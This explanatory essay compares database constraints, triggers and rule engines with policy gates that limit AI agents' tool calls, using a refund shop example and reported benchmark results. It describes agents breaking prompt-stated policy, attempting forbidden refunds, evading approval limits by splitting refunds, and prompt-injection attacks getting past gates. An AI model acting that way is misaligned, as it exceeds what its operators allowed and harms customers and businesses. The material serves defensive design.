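# What database integrity constraints and business rule engines teach about limiting AI agents' actions

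## Constraints, triggers, rule engines and agent limits: the basics

Most business software has to follow rules, such as that a seat on a flight goes to only one passenger, or that a warehouse cannot ship stock it does not have. Since the 1970s, programmers have written many of these rules explicitly and kept them separate from the rest of the program, so that a mistake elsewhere in the code cannot break them. Databases enforce some of them as integrity constraints and triggers, and rule engines, which came out of research on expert systems, run others. Developers now write similar rules for AI agents, which can spend money and change records on someone's behalf. The older rules have gone wrong in well-known ways over decades of use, so they offer some guidance on what to expect from the new ones.

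### A shop with four rules

Take a small online shop. Its database keeps data in tables, grids in which each row records one thing and each column one property of it. One table lists orders, another payments, another refunds. A row in the refunds table gives the order, the amount and the time. An AI agent handles complaints, and it can look up orders, issue refunds and send emails. The owner has laid down four rules:

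1. Refunds on an order never exceed what the customer paid.
2. A refund above $500 needs a manager's approval.
3. The customer must confirm before any refund.
4. The shop refunds faulty goods within 24 hours.

Together they form the shop's policy, the limits that the agent should obey, whether they are written in ordinary language or in code. They look similar but are different kinds of rule. Rule 1 describes what the records must look like at any moment. Rule 2 depends on a single request and who has approved it. Rule 3 sets the order of two events, and Rule 4 requires an action, while the others forbid one.

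### What a database can enforce

To record a refund, the software adds a row to the refunds table and marks the order as refunded. If the machine crashes between the two steps, the records no longer match. Programmers avoid this with a transaction, a group of changes that takes effect as a whole or not at all. *Transactions*, a page in the manual for the widely used open-source database PostgreSQL, explains that the half-finished states are also invisible to anyone else using the database at the time.

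An integrity constraint is a declared condition that stored data must always satisfy, and the database itself enforces it. Grefen and Apers (1993), in *Integrity control in relational database systems*, gave the idea a precise form. A state constraint is a function that takes the entire contents of the database and returns true or false. Rule 1 is one of these. For every order *o*, it requires

total refunds(*o*) ≤ total payments(*o*).

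A transition constraint is true or false for a pair of states, one before a change and one after. Grefen and Apers illustrated it with a database of beer drinkers in which the quantity a person has drunk can never decrease. The shop's equivalent would be that the total refunded on an order never decreases. A transaction that would make either kind of constraint false must not go through.

Grefen and Apers pointed out that data can have integrity in this sense, satisfying every constraint, and still fail to match the world. For example, Rule 1 allows the agent to refund a toaster that works, as long as the amount is correct.

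A trigger is a stored procedure that the database runs automatically when a given event happens and a condition holds. According to *Constraints and Triggers*, Emory University's course notes on Oracle's database, the event is normally the insertion, deletion or update of a row. The shop might use a trigger to queue an email whenever a new row appears in the refunds table. Triggers can also serve as constraints. One example in the notes checks each new person's age and raises an error if it is negative, which cancels the insertion. But while the database works out when to check a constraint, a programmer who uses a trigger instead has to think of every event that could break the condition, and may miss one.

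### Production rules, agents and gates

A production rule is an if-then rule that a program fires when its condition matches the known facts. For example, a rule might open an urgent case if a customer reports an item as faulty and the order has no refund. A rule engine is a program that matches many such rules against the facts, chooses which to fire, and fires them. Firing one rule can add a fact that makes another rule match, so a single complaint may cause a long chain of rules to fire.

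An agent is an AI model that pursues a task by calling tools over many steps. A tool call is one request to run a function. The model produces the function's name and some values, and ordinary software runs the function. *Getting started with Policy in AgentCore*, a tutorial from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, builds a refund tool whose function takes a single value, a whole number of dollars.

Ordinary software runs between the request and the payment, so a developer can put a check there. A gate is code outside the model that allows or refuses each tool call before it runs. In the tutorial, a developer writes the gate's rule in Cedar, Amazon's open-source policy language, to permit refunds below $1,000. A test request for $500 succeeds and one for $2,000 fails. Cedar refuses any call that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids a call overrides one that permits it. A gate is fail-closed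 if it refuses a call when it lacks the information it needs to decide.

The alternative is to put the policy in the prompt, the text that the model reads before it starts, and rely on the model to comply. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) tested this on τ²-bench, in which an agent serves simulated customers under a written company policy. With the policy only in the prompt, 66.3% of the agent's data-changing calls broke it in the airline version and 30.8% in the retail version. With a gate, the figures were 2.6% and 6.9%. A more permissive reading of the rule about confirmation lowers the 66.3% to 36.8%, but the gap between prompt and gate is large on either reading. The agent was a fairly small open model with 26 billion parameters, so these rates are not a good estimate for the strongest current models.

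### Where to write each rule

The shop's owner has four places to choose from: the agent's prompt, the gate, the application code (here, the refund function that the tool call runs) and the database.

| Rule | Prompt | Gate | Application code | Database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Refunds never exceed payments | The agent must find and add up earlier refunds | Works if the gate can see past payments and refunds | The refund function adds up both before it pays | A constraint across tables, or triggers |
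| 2. Manager approves above $500 | The agent must stop and ask | Good fit: the amount is in the call | The function looks for an approval | Every refund row above $500 must name an approver |
| 3. Customer confirms first | The agent judges whether the customer agreed | Works if the gate keeps a history | The function demands a code that the customer receives | Every refund row must point to a confirmation row |
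| 4. Faulty goods within 24 hours | Helps only while the agent is running | Cannot start a refund | A scheduled job finds overdue cases | Needs a timer as well as a rule |

Rule 1 is hard to enforce with a simple gate that reads only the tool call. The tutorial's refund tool receives an amount but no order number, so the gate cannot check whether the shop has already refunded the order. The database can check this because it holds the totals.

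Rule 2 needs more than a yes or no, because the right response to a $700 refund is to refer it to a manager. *Agentao* (2026) describes software for running agents in which a gate allows a call, refuses it, or refers it to a person. The database version of the rule is weaker than it looks, because it can only require the approver column to contain a real manager's name. If the agent fills in that column, the manager may know nothing about the refund.

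Enforcing Rule 3 requires a record of what has already happened. In the policy language of *Sapien* (2026), a developer describes which sequences of tool calls an agent may make, and the gate allows a new call only if it continues one of them. The shop could make "ask the customer" a separate tool and require a call to it before every refund. Yu and colleagues' gate takes its facts from tool results and the user's own messages, never from the model's claims, so an agent writing "the customer has confirmed" does not count as confirmation.

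A gate can't enforce Rule 4, because it checks only the calls that an agent makes, and this rule is violated when nobody makes a required call. An ordinary trigger has a similar problem, because no row is inserted when 24 hours pass. A timed process has to check for overdue cases.

### From Codd to agent policies

People have argued about where rules belong for nearly as long as modern databases have existed. Edgar F. Codd, a mathematician at IBM, invented the relational model, which stores data in tables, in 1969. In 1985 he published a set of rules for products that called themselves relational, and the tenth required them to store integrity constraints in the database, not in application programs. Codd (1990), in *The Relational Model for Database Management*, argued that people can easily bypass a checking package that sits on top of the database, and that the soundness of shared data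 should not depend on any programmer's voluntary act. Vendors had not yet built most of this support, so he advised customers to label the checks in their programs so that they could easily remove them once the products could do the checking.

SQL, the standard language for querying databases, gained a general form of constraint in its 1992 version. The text of that standard, *Database Language SQL*, defines an assertion as a named constraint that can cover "a state required to exist among a number of tables", which is what Rule 1 needs. More than thirty years later, Koppelaars (2025), in *Making SQL Assertions Work*, still found assertions missing from commercial databases. Koppelaars, who works at Oracle, attributed this to the difficulty of making them fast: the database has to work out which changes could break an assertion, avoid rereading every row, and catch two simultaneous transactions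 that break an assertion only in combination. By the time of Kalumin and Deshpande (2026), in *When the Application Layer Is Disposable*, Oracle's 26ai was the only major system that supported assertions, and its support had significant limits. Complex rules on other systems had moved into application code.

Production rules developed separately, in expert systems such as MYCIN, which suggested treatments for bacterial infections, and XCON, which checked and completed orders for Digital Equipment's computers. These systems held specialists' knowledge as hundreds or thousands of if-then rules, and companies built many more of them in the 1980s. The business rules movement later applied the same approach to company policy. The Business Rules Group's *Business Rules Manifesto* (2003) called for businesses to keep rules apart from procedures, run them directly in a rule engine, and let business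 staff check them against one another for consistency. It also said that every rule costs the business something and that a few good rules usually beat many. The movement opposed burying rules in ordinary code partly because nobody could recover them later. BRCommunity's *Business Rules, Business Processes, and Business Agility*, written for the manifesto's tenth anniversary, calls accurate recovery from old systems "virtually impossible" because the original intent has been lost.

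Agent policy languages are the newest of these tools, and there are already many. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) lists Progent, NeMo Guardrails, Invariant Guardrails and AgentSpec, which between them control single calls, conversations and whole histories of actions. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) wrote the policy in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. Their unguarded agents made at least 33 calls that the Lean policy forbade, and the guarded ones made none. Because violations were counted against the Lean version of the policy, this result doesn't show whether that version matches what the company meant.

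Kalumin and Deshpande return to Codd's position for a new reason. Agents increasingly write to databases directly, using code that a model generates for one task and then discards. Checks in the application don't protect the database when an agent bypasses the application.

### Four ways for a rule to fail

Suppose a customer returns a faulty $900 laptop on Saturday evening. Rule 4 gives the shop until Sunday evening, but Rule 2 requires a manager, and the manager is away until Monday. Rules conflict when they give opposite answers or when, as here, no available action satisfies them all. Showing that agents run into conflicts requires a case where the agent could not follow every rule, and a record of what it did. A case where the agent broke one rule when it could have followed both shows only disobedience.

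A rule is brittle when it fails in cases that its author did not have in mind. Such failures include false blocks, where the rule refuses actions that the policy's writers would have allowed, and missed violations, where it permits forbidden actions. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* contains a small example of a false block. The stated requirement is a limit of "$500 or less", but the code permits only amounts under 500, so the gate refuses a refund of exactly $500. Yu and colleagues found a more serious example when an AI model turned "authenticate the user before any action" into code. The resulting rule blocked every tool until the user had logged in, including the two tools that perform the login. Counting refusals is not enough to establish brittleness, since many refusals are correct. Someone has to compare the gate's decisions on calls that agents really make with what the policy's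 writers wanted. One practical method, which Yu and colleagues used, is to replay the rules over recordings of agents working without a gate. In their development tests, one rule would have refused 95.9% of a tool's calls in runs where the agent had done its job properly.

A rule that starts out right can also become wrong through rule drift, the growing mismatch between a rule and the systems, data or practice it was written for. For example, if a developer changes the refund tool to count in cents and nobody tells the gate's maintainer, a $500 limit becomes a $5 limit. Evidence of drift must show that the rule worked at one date and that an identifiable change had made it wrong by a later date. A rule that was wrong from the start is brittle and has not drifted. Agents have been in use for only a few years, so the long histories needed to show drift are probably the hardest evidence to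 find.

A workaround is an unofficial way of getting a task done that avoids a rule or satisfies it only in form. A clerk who cannot reach the manager may pay back the $900 as two refunds of $450, each under the limit and together no more than the customer paid. An override, by contrast, is a permitted way for a person to go ahead despite a rule, such as an emergency code that the owner has issued. An agent's action should count as a workaround only if the record shows that the agent had the rule in its instructions or had run into it, and then reached the forbidden result by another path. Comparing these runs with runs without the rule helps show whether the agent would have taken that path anyway. This test does not require settling what the agent intended. An agent that issues two $450 refunds because the customer returned two faulty phones has not used a workaround.

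## Integrity constraints: how a database refuses a bad write

Suppose the shop's refund function tries to record a $700 refund and leaves the approver column empty. If the owner has declared Rule 2 as an integrity constraint, the database rejects the row and returns an error. It does this whether the request came from the agent, a clerk or a nightly job.

### From declaration to rollback

A programmer declares most constraints as part of a table's definition. For refunds, it could look like this:

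```sql
CREATE TABLE refunds (
  refund_id       INTEGER PRIMARY KEY,
  order_id        INTEGER NOT NULL REFERENCES orders,
  confirmation_id INTEGER NOT NULL UNIQUE REFERENCES confirmations,
  amount          NUMERIC NOT NULL CHECK (amount > 0),
  approver_id     INTEGER REFERENCES managers,
  refunded_at     TIMESTAMP NOT NULL,
  CHECK (amount <= 500 OR approver_id IS NOT NULL)
);
```

If a table already holds data when the programmer adds a constraint, the database normally checks the old rows first. Grefen and Apers explained that if the condition is already false, later updates will probably all fail. An organization with untidy records can skip this check in Oracle. The *CREATE ASSERTION* page of Oracle's database manual describes a NOVALIDATE setting that checks only new changes.

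From then on, any program that changes the table does so inside a transaction. The database makes the changes provisionally and tests the constraints they might break. If all the constraints hold, it commits the transaction, which makes the changes permanent. If one fails, it usually rolls the transaction back, which undoes all its changes. If the transaction had already marked the order as refunded, the rollback removes that mark too.

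Some designs repair the data instead of rejecting the write. In an example from Grefen and Apers, someone adds a beer from an unknown brewery, and the database creates a brewery of that name with its other details blank. In the shop, the same repair would create a false order whenever a refund referred to one that didn't exist. The missing order is the best evidence that something is wrong, so here the database should reject the refund.

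### What each kind of constraint refuses

| Constraint | What it requires of refunds | A write it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| NOT NULL | Every refund has an amount | A refund with the amount left blank |
| CHECK | The amount is above zero, and above $500 there is an approver | A refund of −$50, or of $700 with no approver |
| UNIQUE | Each confirmation belongs to one refund | A second refund that reuses the same confirmation |
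| Foreign key (REFERENCES) | The order exists in the orders table | A refund for order 9999 when the shop has no such order |
| Assertion | The confirmation concerns the same order and came first | A refund that points to a confirmation for another order |

In SQL, comparing a missing value with a number gives "unknown" rather than true or false, and a CHECK constraint rejects a write only when the result is false. With only the check that the amount is above zero, the database would accept a refund with no amount. A CHECK constraint is therefore not fail-closed by itself, and the programmer has to rule out missing values separately with NOT NULL.

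The SQL standard lets a CHECK look at other rows, but Kalumin and Deshpande note that PostgreSQL and most other databases restrict it to the row that is changing. Unique and foreign keys do reach other rows. They are cheap because the database keeps an index, a sorted structure in which it can quickly look up one value. For other conditions across rows or tables, the standard offers the assertion. The one in the table's last row would be:

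```sql
CREATE ASSERTION confirmed_first CHECK (
  NOT EXISTS (
    SELECT 'unconfirmed refund' FROM refunds r
    WHERE NOT EXISTS (
      SELECT 'confirmation' FROM confirmations c
      WHERE c.confirmation_id = r.confirmation_id
        AND c.order_id = r.order_id
        AND c.confirmed_at < r.refunded_at)));
```

In words, there must be no refund that lacks an earlier confirmation for the same order.

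### States, transitions and histories

Let *D* be the contents of the database, *T* a transaction and *T(D)* the contents after it. With a state constraint φ, the database accepts *T* only if

φ(*T(D)*) is true.

Suppose a customer has paid $600 for an order and the shop has refunded $200. A transaction that adds a $500 refund would bring total refunds to $700, above the $600 paid, so φ(*T(D)*) is false and the database rejects it. If φ is true at the start and every committed transaction passes this test, φ stays true after any number of transactions.

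Grefen and Apers call a transaction correct if it breaks no constraint on the current data, and safe if it would break none on any valid data. "Refund $300" is correct when the customer has $400 left to claim, but it is not safe, because it would exceed the payments on an order with less than $300 left to refund. A programmer can make the refund function safe by building the check into it. The database checks only correctness, one transaction at a time, so the constraint still works when nobody has reviewed the code that sends the change.

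With a transition constraint, the database accepts *T* only if

φ(*D*, *D′*) is true, where *D′* = *T(D)*.

Rule 1 alone would let an agent delete an old $200 refund row and then refund the $200 again, because each resulting state satisfies the rule. The deletion would be stopped by the shop's transition constraint, which forbids any decrease in the total refunded on an order.

Rule 3 concerns the order of events, so it fits most naturally as a history constraint. Here a gate allows a proposed call only if

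φ(past calls + proposed call) is true.

In 1993, Grefen and Apers questioned whether constraints over more than one step had much practical relevance, and called the methods for enforcing them either restricted or very inefficient. A database runs for years, and keeping every past state takes a lot of storage. Programmers usually store just the events that matter as rows, like those in the confirmations table, so that a state constraint can check them. An agent's session may contain only a few dozen calls, so a gate can keep the whole list. This makes history constraints much more practical for agents than they were for databases.

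### When only deferred checking works

A database can check a constraint immediately after each statement or defer the check until the transaction commits. Immediate checking is the default in Oracle's database and reports errors early, but it rejects some valid changes.

Suppose the shop requires that every order marked "refunded" has a refund row, and that every refund row belongs to an order marked "refunded". Whichever change the program makes first breaks one of these rules, so immediate checking would block every refund. With deferred checking, the program makes both changes and the database tests only the result. Oracle uses a similar example, a quiz in which each question needs at least one answer choice and each choice needs an existing question.

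When checks are deferred, a program may do a lot of work before a check fails and the database undoes all of it. Some early systems checked constraints at intermediate points so that they could undo only part of a transaction, though Grefen and Apers noted that this fits badly with the all-or-nothing principle of transactions.

### Why assertions took more than thirty years

In *SQL Assertions / Declarative multi-row constraints*, Koppelaars (2016) told Oracle's users that the company was considering supporting assertions, which had been in the SQL standard since 1992. Oracle added them in release 23.26.1 of its database, part of version 26ai.

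The simplest way to enforce an assertion is to run its whole query again after every change. With a million refunds on record, each new refund would mean rereading all of them. In an older PostgreSQL discussion, *assertions and constraint triggers*, the developer Tom Lane argued that the feature would be useless in practice without a way to avoid such full scans. In February 2026, Magueta offered in *CREATE ASSERTION* to start work on the feature for PostgreSQL. "Everyone who has looked at that has run away screaming", Lane replied, citing performance, complexity and deadlocks, in which transactions wait for each other indefinitely.

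Lane also pointed out that, under the standard's definition of assertions, someone with permission only to read the refunds table could stop the shop from issuing refunds by declaring that the table must never contain more rows than it does today. Oracle added a separate permission for assertions that refer to another user's tables.

Joe Wildish, replying in the same thread, explained how a database can avoid most of the rereading. First it works out which changes could make the assertion false. For `confirmed_first`, these are inserting a refund and deleting a confirmation, so the database can skip the check when a refund is deleted or a confirmation is inserted. Then it puts the values from the changed row into the query. When the agent adds a refund that points to confirmation 73, the database only has to look for that confirmation and compare its order number and time. Wildish said Oracle's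 method works in essentially this way.

Transactions that run at the same time can each satisfy an assertion on their own but break it together. Preventing this requires a separate method, such as the one Koppelaars, Oriol and colleagues describe in *UQJG*.

Oracle's version does not allow sums, counts or grouping, so the shop cannot write Rule 1 directly as an assertion. It could store a running total of refunds on each order and use a CHECK to compare that with the payments, but other code would have to keep the total accurate. Oracle also forbids any reference to the current time, which rules out "no faulty order is more than 24 hours old without a refund". Conditions can nest at most three levels deep, and the checks work only under the database's default way of separating simultaneous transactions. Rules 2 and 3 fit within these limits. Oracle's *Maintaining Data Integrity in Database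 Applications* recommends an ordinary constraint over an assertion whenever the constraint can express the rule.

### What a constraint cannot detect

A constraint depends only on stored data, so it gives the same result whenever two situations produce the same rows. Rule 1 permits a refund for a working toaster, and adding a "reason" column would not change that. If the column allows only "faulty", "late" or "wrong item", the constraint will reject "sdfgh" but accept "faulty" for the same toaster. It will accept "faulty" whether the agent checked the complaint, believed a dishonest customer or picked the first permitted value to get the write through.

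More constraints can narrow the gap. The shop could require a row from the returns desk in which an employee records the fault. That row could still be false, but it gives the shop a second source. The constraint is informative only to the extent that this source is independent of the agent.

### Constraints over an agent's calls

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, built Agent-C, a gate that enforces history constraints. Its policy language has a `Before` form, which requires an earlier call, and an `After` form, which requires a later one. Other forms set conditions on all calls of a tool or demand that a certain call or sequence occurs. Rule 3 would use `Before`:

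∀*t* [ call(*t*) = refund(*o*, *a*) ⇒ ∃*t′* < *t* : call(*t′*) = confirm(*o*, *a*) and output(*t′*) = "yes" ]

That is, before the agent refunds amount *a* on order *o*, it must have called a confirmation tool for the same order and amount, and the tool must have returned "yes".

Rules can also use current data. One policy in the tests allows a refund only to the original payment method or to a gift card. The list of past calls may not show how the customer paid, so Agent-C queries the shop's system. In one scenario, a simulated customer who had paid by credit card demanded a refund through PayPal. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the policy in its prompt, tried to issue the PayPal refund. With Agent-C in place, the agent refused and passed the case to a person.

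Each time the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the list and gives the list and the policy to a solver, a program that works out whether a logical formula can be true. The solver checks whether any continuation of the list could still satisfy the policy. If none can, the call does not run and the model tries again. Like a deferred constraint, an `After` duty that the agent has not yet fulfilled does not block a call, because the agent may fulfil it later.

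Kamath and colleagues tested this on τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, with 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. Another AI model played the customers. The table gives results for the two commercial models and the largest of the three open ones. A completed task counts only if the agent also followed the policy.

| Model | Setting | Runs within policy, no gate | Tasks completed, no gate | Tasks completed, Agent-C |
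|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Retail | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5 | Retail | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | Retail | 37.7% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | Airline | 35.3% | 17.3% | 35.8% |

With Agent-C, every run stayed within the policy. The design nearly guarantees this, since the gate refuses whatever its specification forbids. The completion rates are more informative, because a gate that blocked too much would have lowered them. The team also wrote 17 hostile scenarios for each setting and listed the harmful actions by hand. Without a gate, Sonnet 4.5 took harmful actions in 29.4% of the retail runs and GPT-5 in 3.9%. With Agent-C, neither model ever did. These models are all from 2025, and stronger ones may break the policy less often without a gate. The gate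 also slows the agent. Ordinary tasks with Qwen3-32B took an average of 480 seconds with the gate and 333 without it.

The limit from the previous section also applies to rules about confirmation. To enforce them, the team gave the agent a tool called `action_confirmed`, which only records the customer's approval. The gate can verify that the agent called this tool, but not that the customer agreed.

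### Policies written for a single task

Agent-C enforces one policy on all customers, much as a database enforces one set of constraints on all transactions. *Sapien*, from Google, is for general assistants, where the right limits depend on what the user has asked for, so an AI model writes a new policy for each task. The model's only inputs are the user's request and the tool descriptions, so text an attacker has planted in an email cannot influence the policy.

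If the user writes "refund the person who sent me money last week", the policy requires the agent to list the transactions first. It then permits a payment only to someone who appears in last week's transactions, and only for the amount they sent. The policy stores the listed transactions in a variable and checks the payment against them. A plain list of permitted tools would have to allow payments to anyone, for any amount, throughout the task.

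The tests covered 97 short tasks from a benchmark called AgentDojo and 108 longer ones from Toolathlon, with four models, though three of the models did only 20 of the Toolathlon tasks. To test security, the team assumed that an attacker already controlled the agent completely, and looked for any sequence of calls that the policy would allow and that would achieve the attacker's goal. This test is demanding because the model's own resistance to attack doesn't count. *Sapien* stopped 93–95% of 949 attacks on AgentDojo, compared with 83–87% for a list of permitted tools. On the full Toolathlon set, where most attacks misuse tools that the task needs, *Sapien* stopped 64.6% of 212 attacks, while the list stopped 32.4%.

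Most of the attacks that got through (82% on AgentDojo and 84% on Toolathlon) depended on meaning. In one Toolathlon scenario, the attacker wants a summary of interview feedback to turn a rejection into a strong recommendation to hire. A rule about tool names and file paths cannot distinguish the false summary from an accurate one.

The agents completed almost as many tasks as they did with no policy, between one and five fewer of the 97 on AgentDojo, depending on the model. After a refusal on Toolathlon, the agents found a permitted call within one retry 84% of the time. On AgentDojo there were only 54 refusals, but just 17 of them led to a permitted call, and 11 of the 20 tasks with a refusal failed. Most of these refusals blocked the task's main action, such as changing a scheduled payment, which the agent could not do any other way. A programmer has usually decided in advance what an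 application does when a database rejects a change, but an agent has to work out what to do next from the error message.

### Constraints on what a model writes

*Sapien* can also use a second AI model to answer a narrow yes-or-no question, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document. *Semantic Integrity Constraints* (Lee, Chan and colleagues, 2025) proposed something similar for databases whose queries call language models. A semantic integrity constraint guards a query against bad output from a model, rather than guarding stored data against bad changes as an ordinary constraint does.

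The main example comes from hospital records. A query has a model extract each patient's laboratory results, summarise the medical history and pick out patients who probably have sepsis. The user then adds conditions with the word ASSERT. A domain constraint requires a date of birth to have a certain format. A grounding constraint requires an answer to come from the source, and a soundness constraint requires the model's reasoning to be valid. Others require the output to be relevant, or to include or leave out certain content.

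Some of these checks are exact, like a database CHECK on a number. If the model is supposed to copy a passage, ordinary code can test whether the passage appears in the record. Judging whether a summary is faithful, or whether the reasoning about sepsis is sound, usually takes another model, which can be wrong. Lee and colleagues therefore describe the reliability of such a check by its precision (the share of reported violations that are real) and its recall (the share of real violations that it finds).

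The system also responds to failure differently. It can run the model again a set number of times, after which the user's settings determine whether it cancels the query, drops the record or continues with the faulty output. With the last option, the constraint is only a warning. The proposal describes a design but reports no experiments, so it gives no evidence of how often such checks would catch errors.

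For the shop, a grounding constraint could check that the words "stopped heating after two days" appear in the customer's complaint. This would catch a fault invented by the agent, but not one invented by the customer.

### What a rollback cannot undo

A rollback works because nobody outside the transaction has used its changes before the commit. Most tool calls, however, take effect at once. Suppose the agent emails a customer that $700 is on its way and then requests the refund, which the database rejects because no manager has approved it. The rollback removes the refund row but can't undo the email the customer has already received.

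The shop can avoid this failure if the email tool adds a row to a queue in the same transaction as the refund, and a separate program sends the queued emails after the commit. A rollback would then remove the unsent email too. But this works only for effects that can wait until the commit. Agents often need the result of one call to choose the next. For example, an agent that has to ask the customer a question cannot wait until the task is finished to send it.

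The refund is harder to undo than the database row that records it. Once the card company has paid the customer, deleting the row only makes the records wrong. To recover the money, the shop has to charge the customer again, which is a new transaction and may fail.

This weakens the comparison between deferred constraints and Agent-C's `After` rules. When a deferred check fails, the database undoes the whole transaction, but when an agent stops with an `After` duty unfulfilled, Agent-C marks the run as ended in error and the calls already made stand. If an action can't be reversed, every condition has to hold before the call. *Sapien* checks each call in advance but leaves open whether a large transfer or a deletion also needs a person's approval. That depends on how reversible the action is and how much risk the user accepts, and neither can be determined from the request alone.

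An agent can also do something irreversible without calling a tool. One attacker goal in the AgentDojo tests was only to make the agent output a certain sentence, and it accounted for 36% of the successful attacks against *Sapien*. If the shop's agent tells a customer in the chat that a full refund is coming, there is no tool call for a gate to block.

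## Where the check sits: prompt, application code or database

A database can enforce only the rules declared in it. For about twenty years, many web developers have written their rules in the application instead, and agent developers often put theirs in the prompt. The choice affects who can bypass a rule by accident and whether the rule still works when two requests arrive at once.

### Why checks moved into the application

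Programmers who build websites with Ruby on Rails, a popular framework, rarely write SQL. An object-relational mapper (ORM) presents each database row as an object in the programming language and generates the SQL. The shop's refunds could look like this in Rails:

```ruby
class Refund < ApplicationRecord
  belongs_to :order
  validates :confirmation_id, presence: true, uniqueness: true
  validates :amount, numericality: { greater_than: 0 }
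end
```

Before saving a refund, Rails runs the validations, the lines that start with `validates`. The `belongs_to` line declares an association, which is roughly equivalent to a foreign key. These lines set much the same rules as the SQL table definition in the previous section, but Rails checks them, and the database stores whatever Rails sends.

David Heinemeier Hansson, who created Rails, wanted all business logic in one place and called stored procedures and constraints "vile and reckless destroyers of coherence" (quoted in Bailis, Fekete and colleagues, 2015, *Feral Concurrency Control*). The paper also reports the Rails documentation's more practical reasons for validating data in the application: validations work with any database, end users can't bypass them, and they are convenient to test and maintain.

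Validation in application code also lets the developer show the customer a clear error message, such as "please enter an amount above zero". When a database constraint fails, the application gets a low-level error that developers rarely handle, according to Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Application Data Constraints to Optimize Database-Backed Web Applications*. The session then probably crashes, and the user loses everything typed into the form. Application code can also express conditions that the database doesn't support. Liu and colleagues ran a program that finds constraints in source code on 14 popular web applications. It found 4,039 constraints, an average of 289 per application, and developers had declared few of them in the database.

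End users who go through the website can't bypass validations, but a program that writes SQL directly can. Even inside Rails, some methods save data without running the validations, as *Weird Tricks to Write Faster, More Correct Database Queries* points out.

### How 67 Rails applications protected their data

Bailis and colleagues studied how developers used these tools, and whether the tools worked, in 67 open-source Rails applications, including the forum software Discourse and the online shop Spree. Together the applications had 1.77 million lines of code and 1,957 tables. They contained 259 transactions, an average of 0.13 per table, and 9,986 validations and associations, or 5.1 per table. *Feral Concurrency Control* found that every application used some validations or associations, while 46 used transactions and only six used locks. Spree's six transactions covered steps such as cancelling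 an order and moving stock between warehouses, but not placing an order.

Rails runs each set of validations, and the save that follows, inside a database transaction. Whether this is enough depends on the isolation level, which sets how strictly the database separates transactions that run at the same time. At the strictest level, called serializable, the result must be the same as if the transactions had run one after another. PostgreSQL defaults to a weaker level, at which each statement can read whatever other transactions committed before it started. Bailis and colleagues found no application that had changed its database's default isolation level.

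They then asked which validations are safe anyway. Their test takes valid data *D* and two changes, *r*₁ and *r*₂, that each pass the check alone, and merges them. For insertions, the check φ is safe if

φ(*D* + *r*₁) and φ(*D* + *r*₂) together always imply φ(*D* + *r*₁ + *r*₂).

The rule "every refund is above zero" passes this test because two positive refunds are still positive when both are in the table. The shop's rule that every refund above $500 has an approver also passes. The rule "each confirmation belongs to one refund" fails because two requests can each check that confirmation 73 is unused, and then both use it.

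By this test, 86.9% of the uses of Rails' built-in validations are safe when requests only insert data, but 36.6% are safe when requests also delete data. Deletions make more uses unsafe because a check may depend on a row that another request is removing, such as the order a refund belongs to.

Bailis and colleagues ran between 1 and 64 Rails processes at once, all trying to save records with the same values. The uniqueness validation cut duplicates by about a factor of ten, but roughly 700 still got through. Checks on associations failed in a similar way, leaving users attached to records that no longer existed. The workload was meant to provoke collisions, and the validations did better under less extreme workloads. The researchers acknowledged that many applications may have so little simultaneous activity that validations are good enough. But a unique index in the database was already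 a well-known way to prevent duplicates, and the Rails documentation itself warned that the validation could let them through.

### Two refunds that pass the same check

Rule 1, that refunds never exceed payments, also fails the merge test. Suppose a customer who has paid $600 complains once in the chat and once by phone. The agent and a clerk each decide to refund $400, and the refund function adds up earlier refunds before it pays.

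| Step | Agent's request | Clerk's request | Refunds on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adds up earlier refunds: $0 | | $0 |
| 2 | | Adds up earlier refunds: $0 | $0 |
| 3 | $0 + $400 ≤ $600, so it passes | | $0 |
| 4 | | $0 + $400 ≤ $600, so it passes | $0 |
| 5 | Adds a $400 refund and commits | | $400 |
| 6 | | Adds a $400 refund and commits | $800 |

Both requests ran the correct check on correct data, but the shop still refunded $200 too much. Programmers call this a check-then-act race. Wrapping each request in a transaction doesn't prevent it at PostgreSQL's default isolation level, because the clerk's request read the total before the agent's refund was committed.

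The shop could run both transactions at the serializable level. The database would then cancel one of them, and the application would have to try it again. Or each request could lock the order's row before adding up the refunds, but that works only if every program that issues refunds takes the same lock. A third method is to keep a running total on the order and combine the check and the change in one statement:

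```sql
UPDATE orders
SET refunded = refunded + 400
WHERE order_id = 73 AND refunded + 400 <= paid;
```

Both requests now have to change the same row, so the second waits for the first. The database then tests the condition against the new total of $400, finds that another $400 would be too much, and changes nothing. The refund function has to check whether a row changed, and stop before it pays if none did. If the table also has the constraint `CHECK (refunded <= paid)`, the database rejects an excessive refund with an error even when the program omits the condition.

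A small shop might run for years without a collision like this, but that is weak evidence of safety. Warszawski and Bailis (2017) pointed out in *ACIDRain* that low traffic hides such errors and that an attacker can send simultaneous requests on purpose. An agent could also cause the race without an attacker, for example by repeating a refund call that seemed to have timed out but was still running.

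Developers who know about races often write their own locks. *Many Faces of Ad Hoc Transactions* examined 91 pieces of such code in eight popular web applications, 71 of them in important functions such as checkout and payment. It found concurrency errors in 53, and 28 of those could have serious consequences, such as overcharging customers. The most common cause was a faulty lock.

The same study found good reasons for coordinating in the application. Ten of the 91 cases spanned several web requests. In Discourse, for instance, a user opens a post, edits it and then saves it, and a version number shows whether someone else has changed the post in the meantime. A database transaction that stayed open that long would hold up other work. Another eight cases coordinated the database with another system. An agent's refund has both features, since the agent may wait minutes for the customer's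 answer and the money moves through a card company.

### An instruction that dropped out of the prompt

Older software has no real equivalent of a rule in the prompt. The agent's instructions share the model's limited context window with the data it is handling, and a large enough task can push the instructions out.

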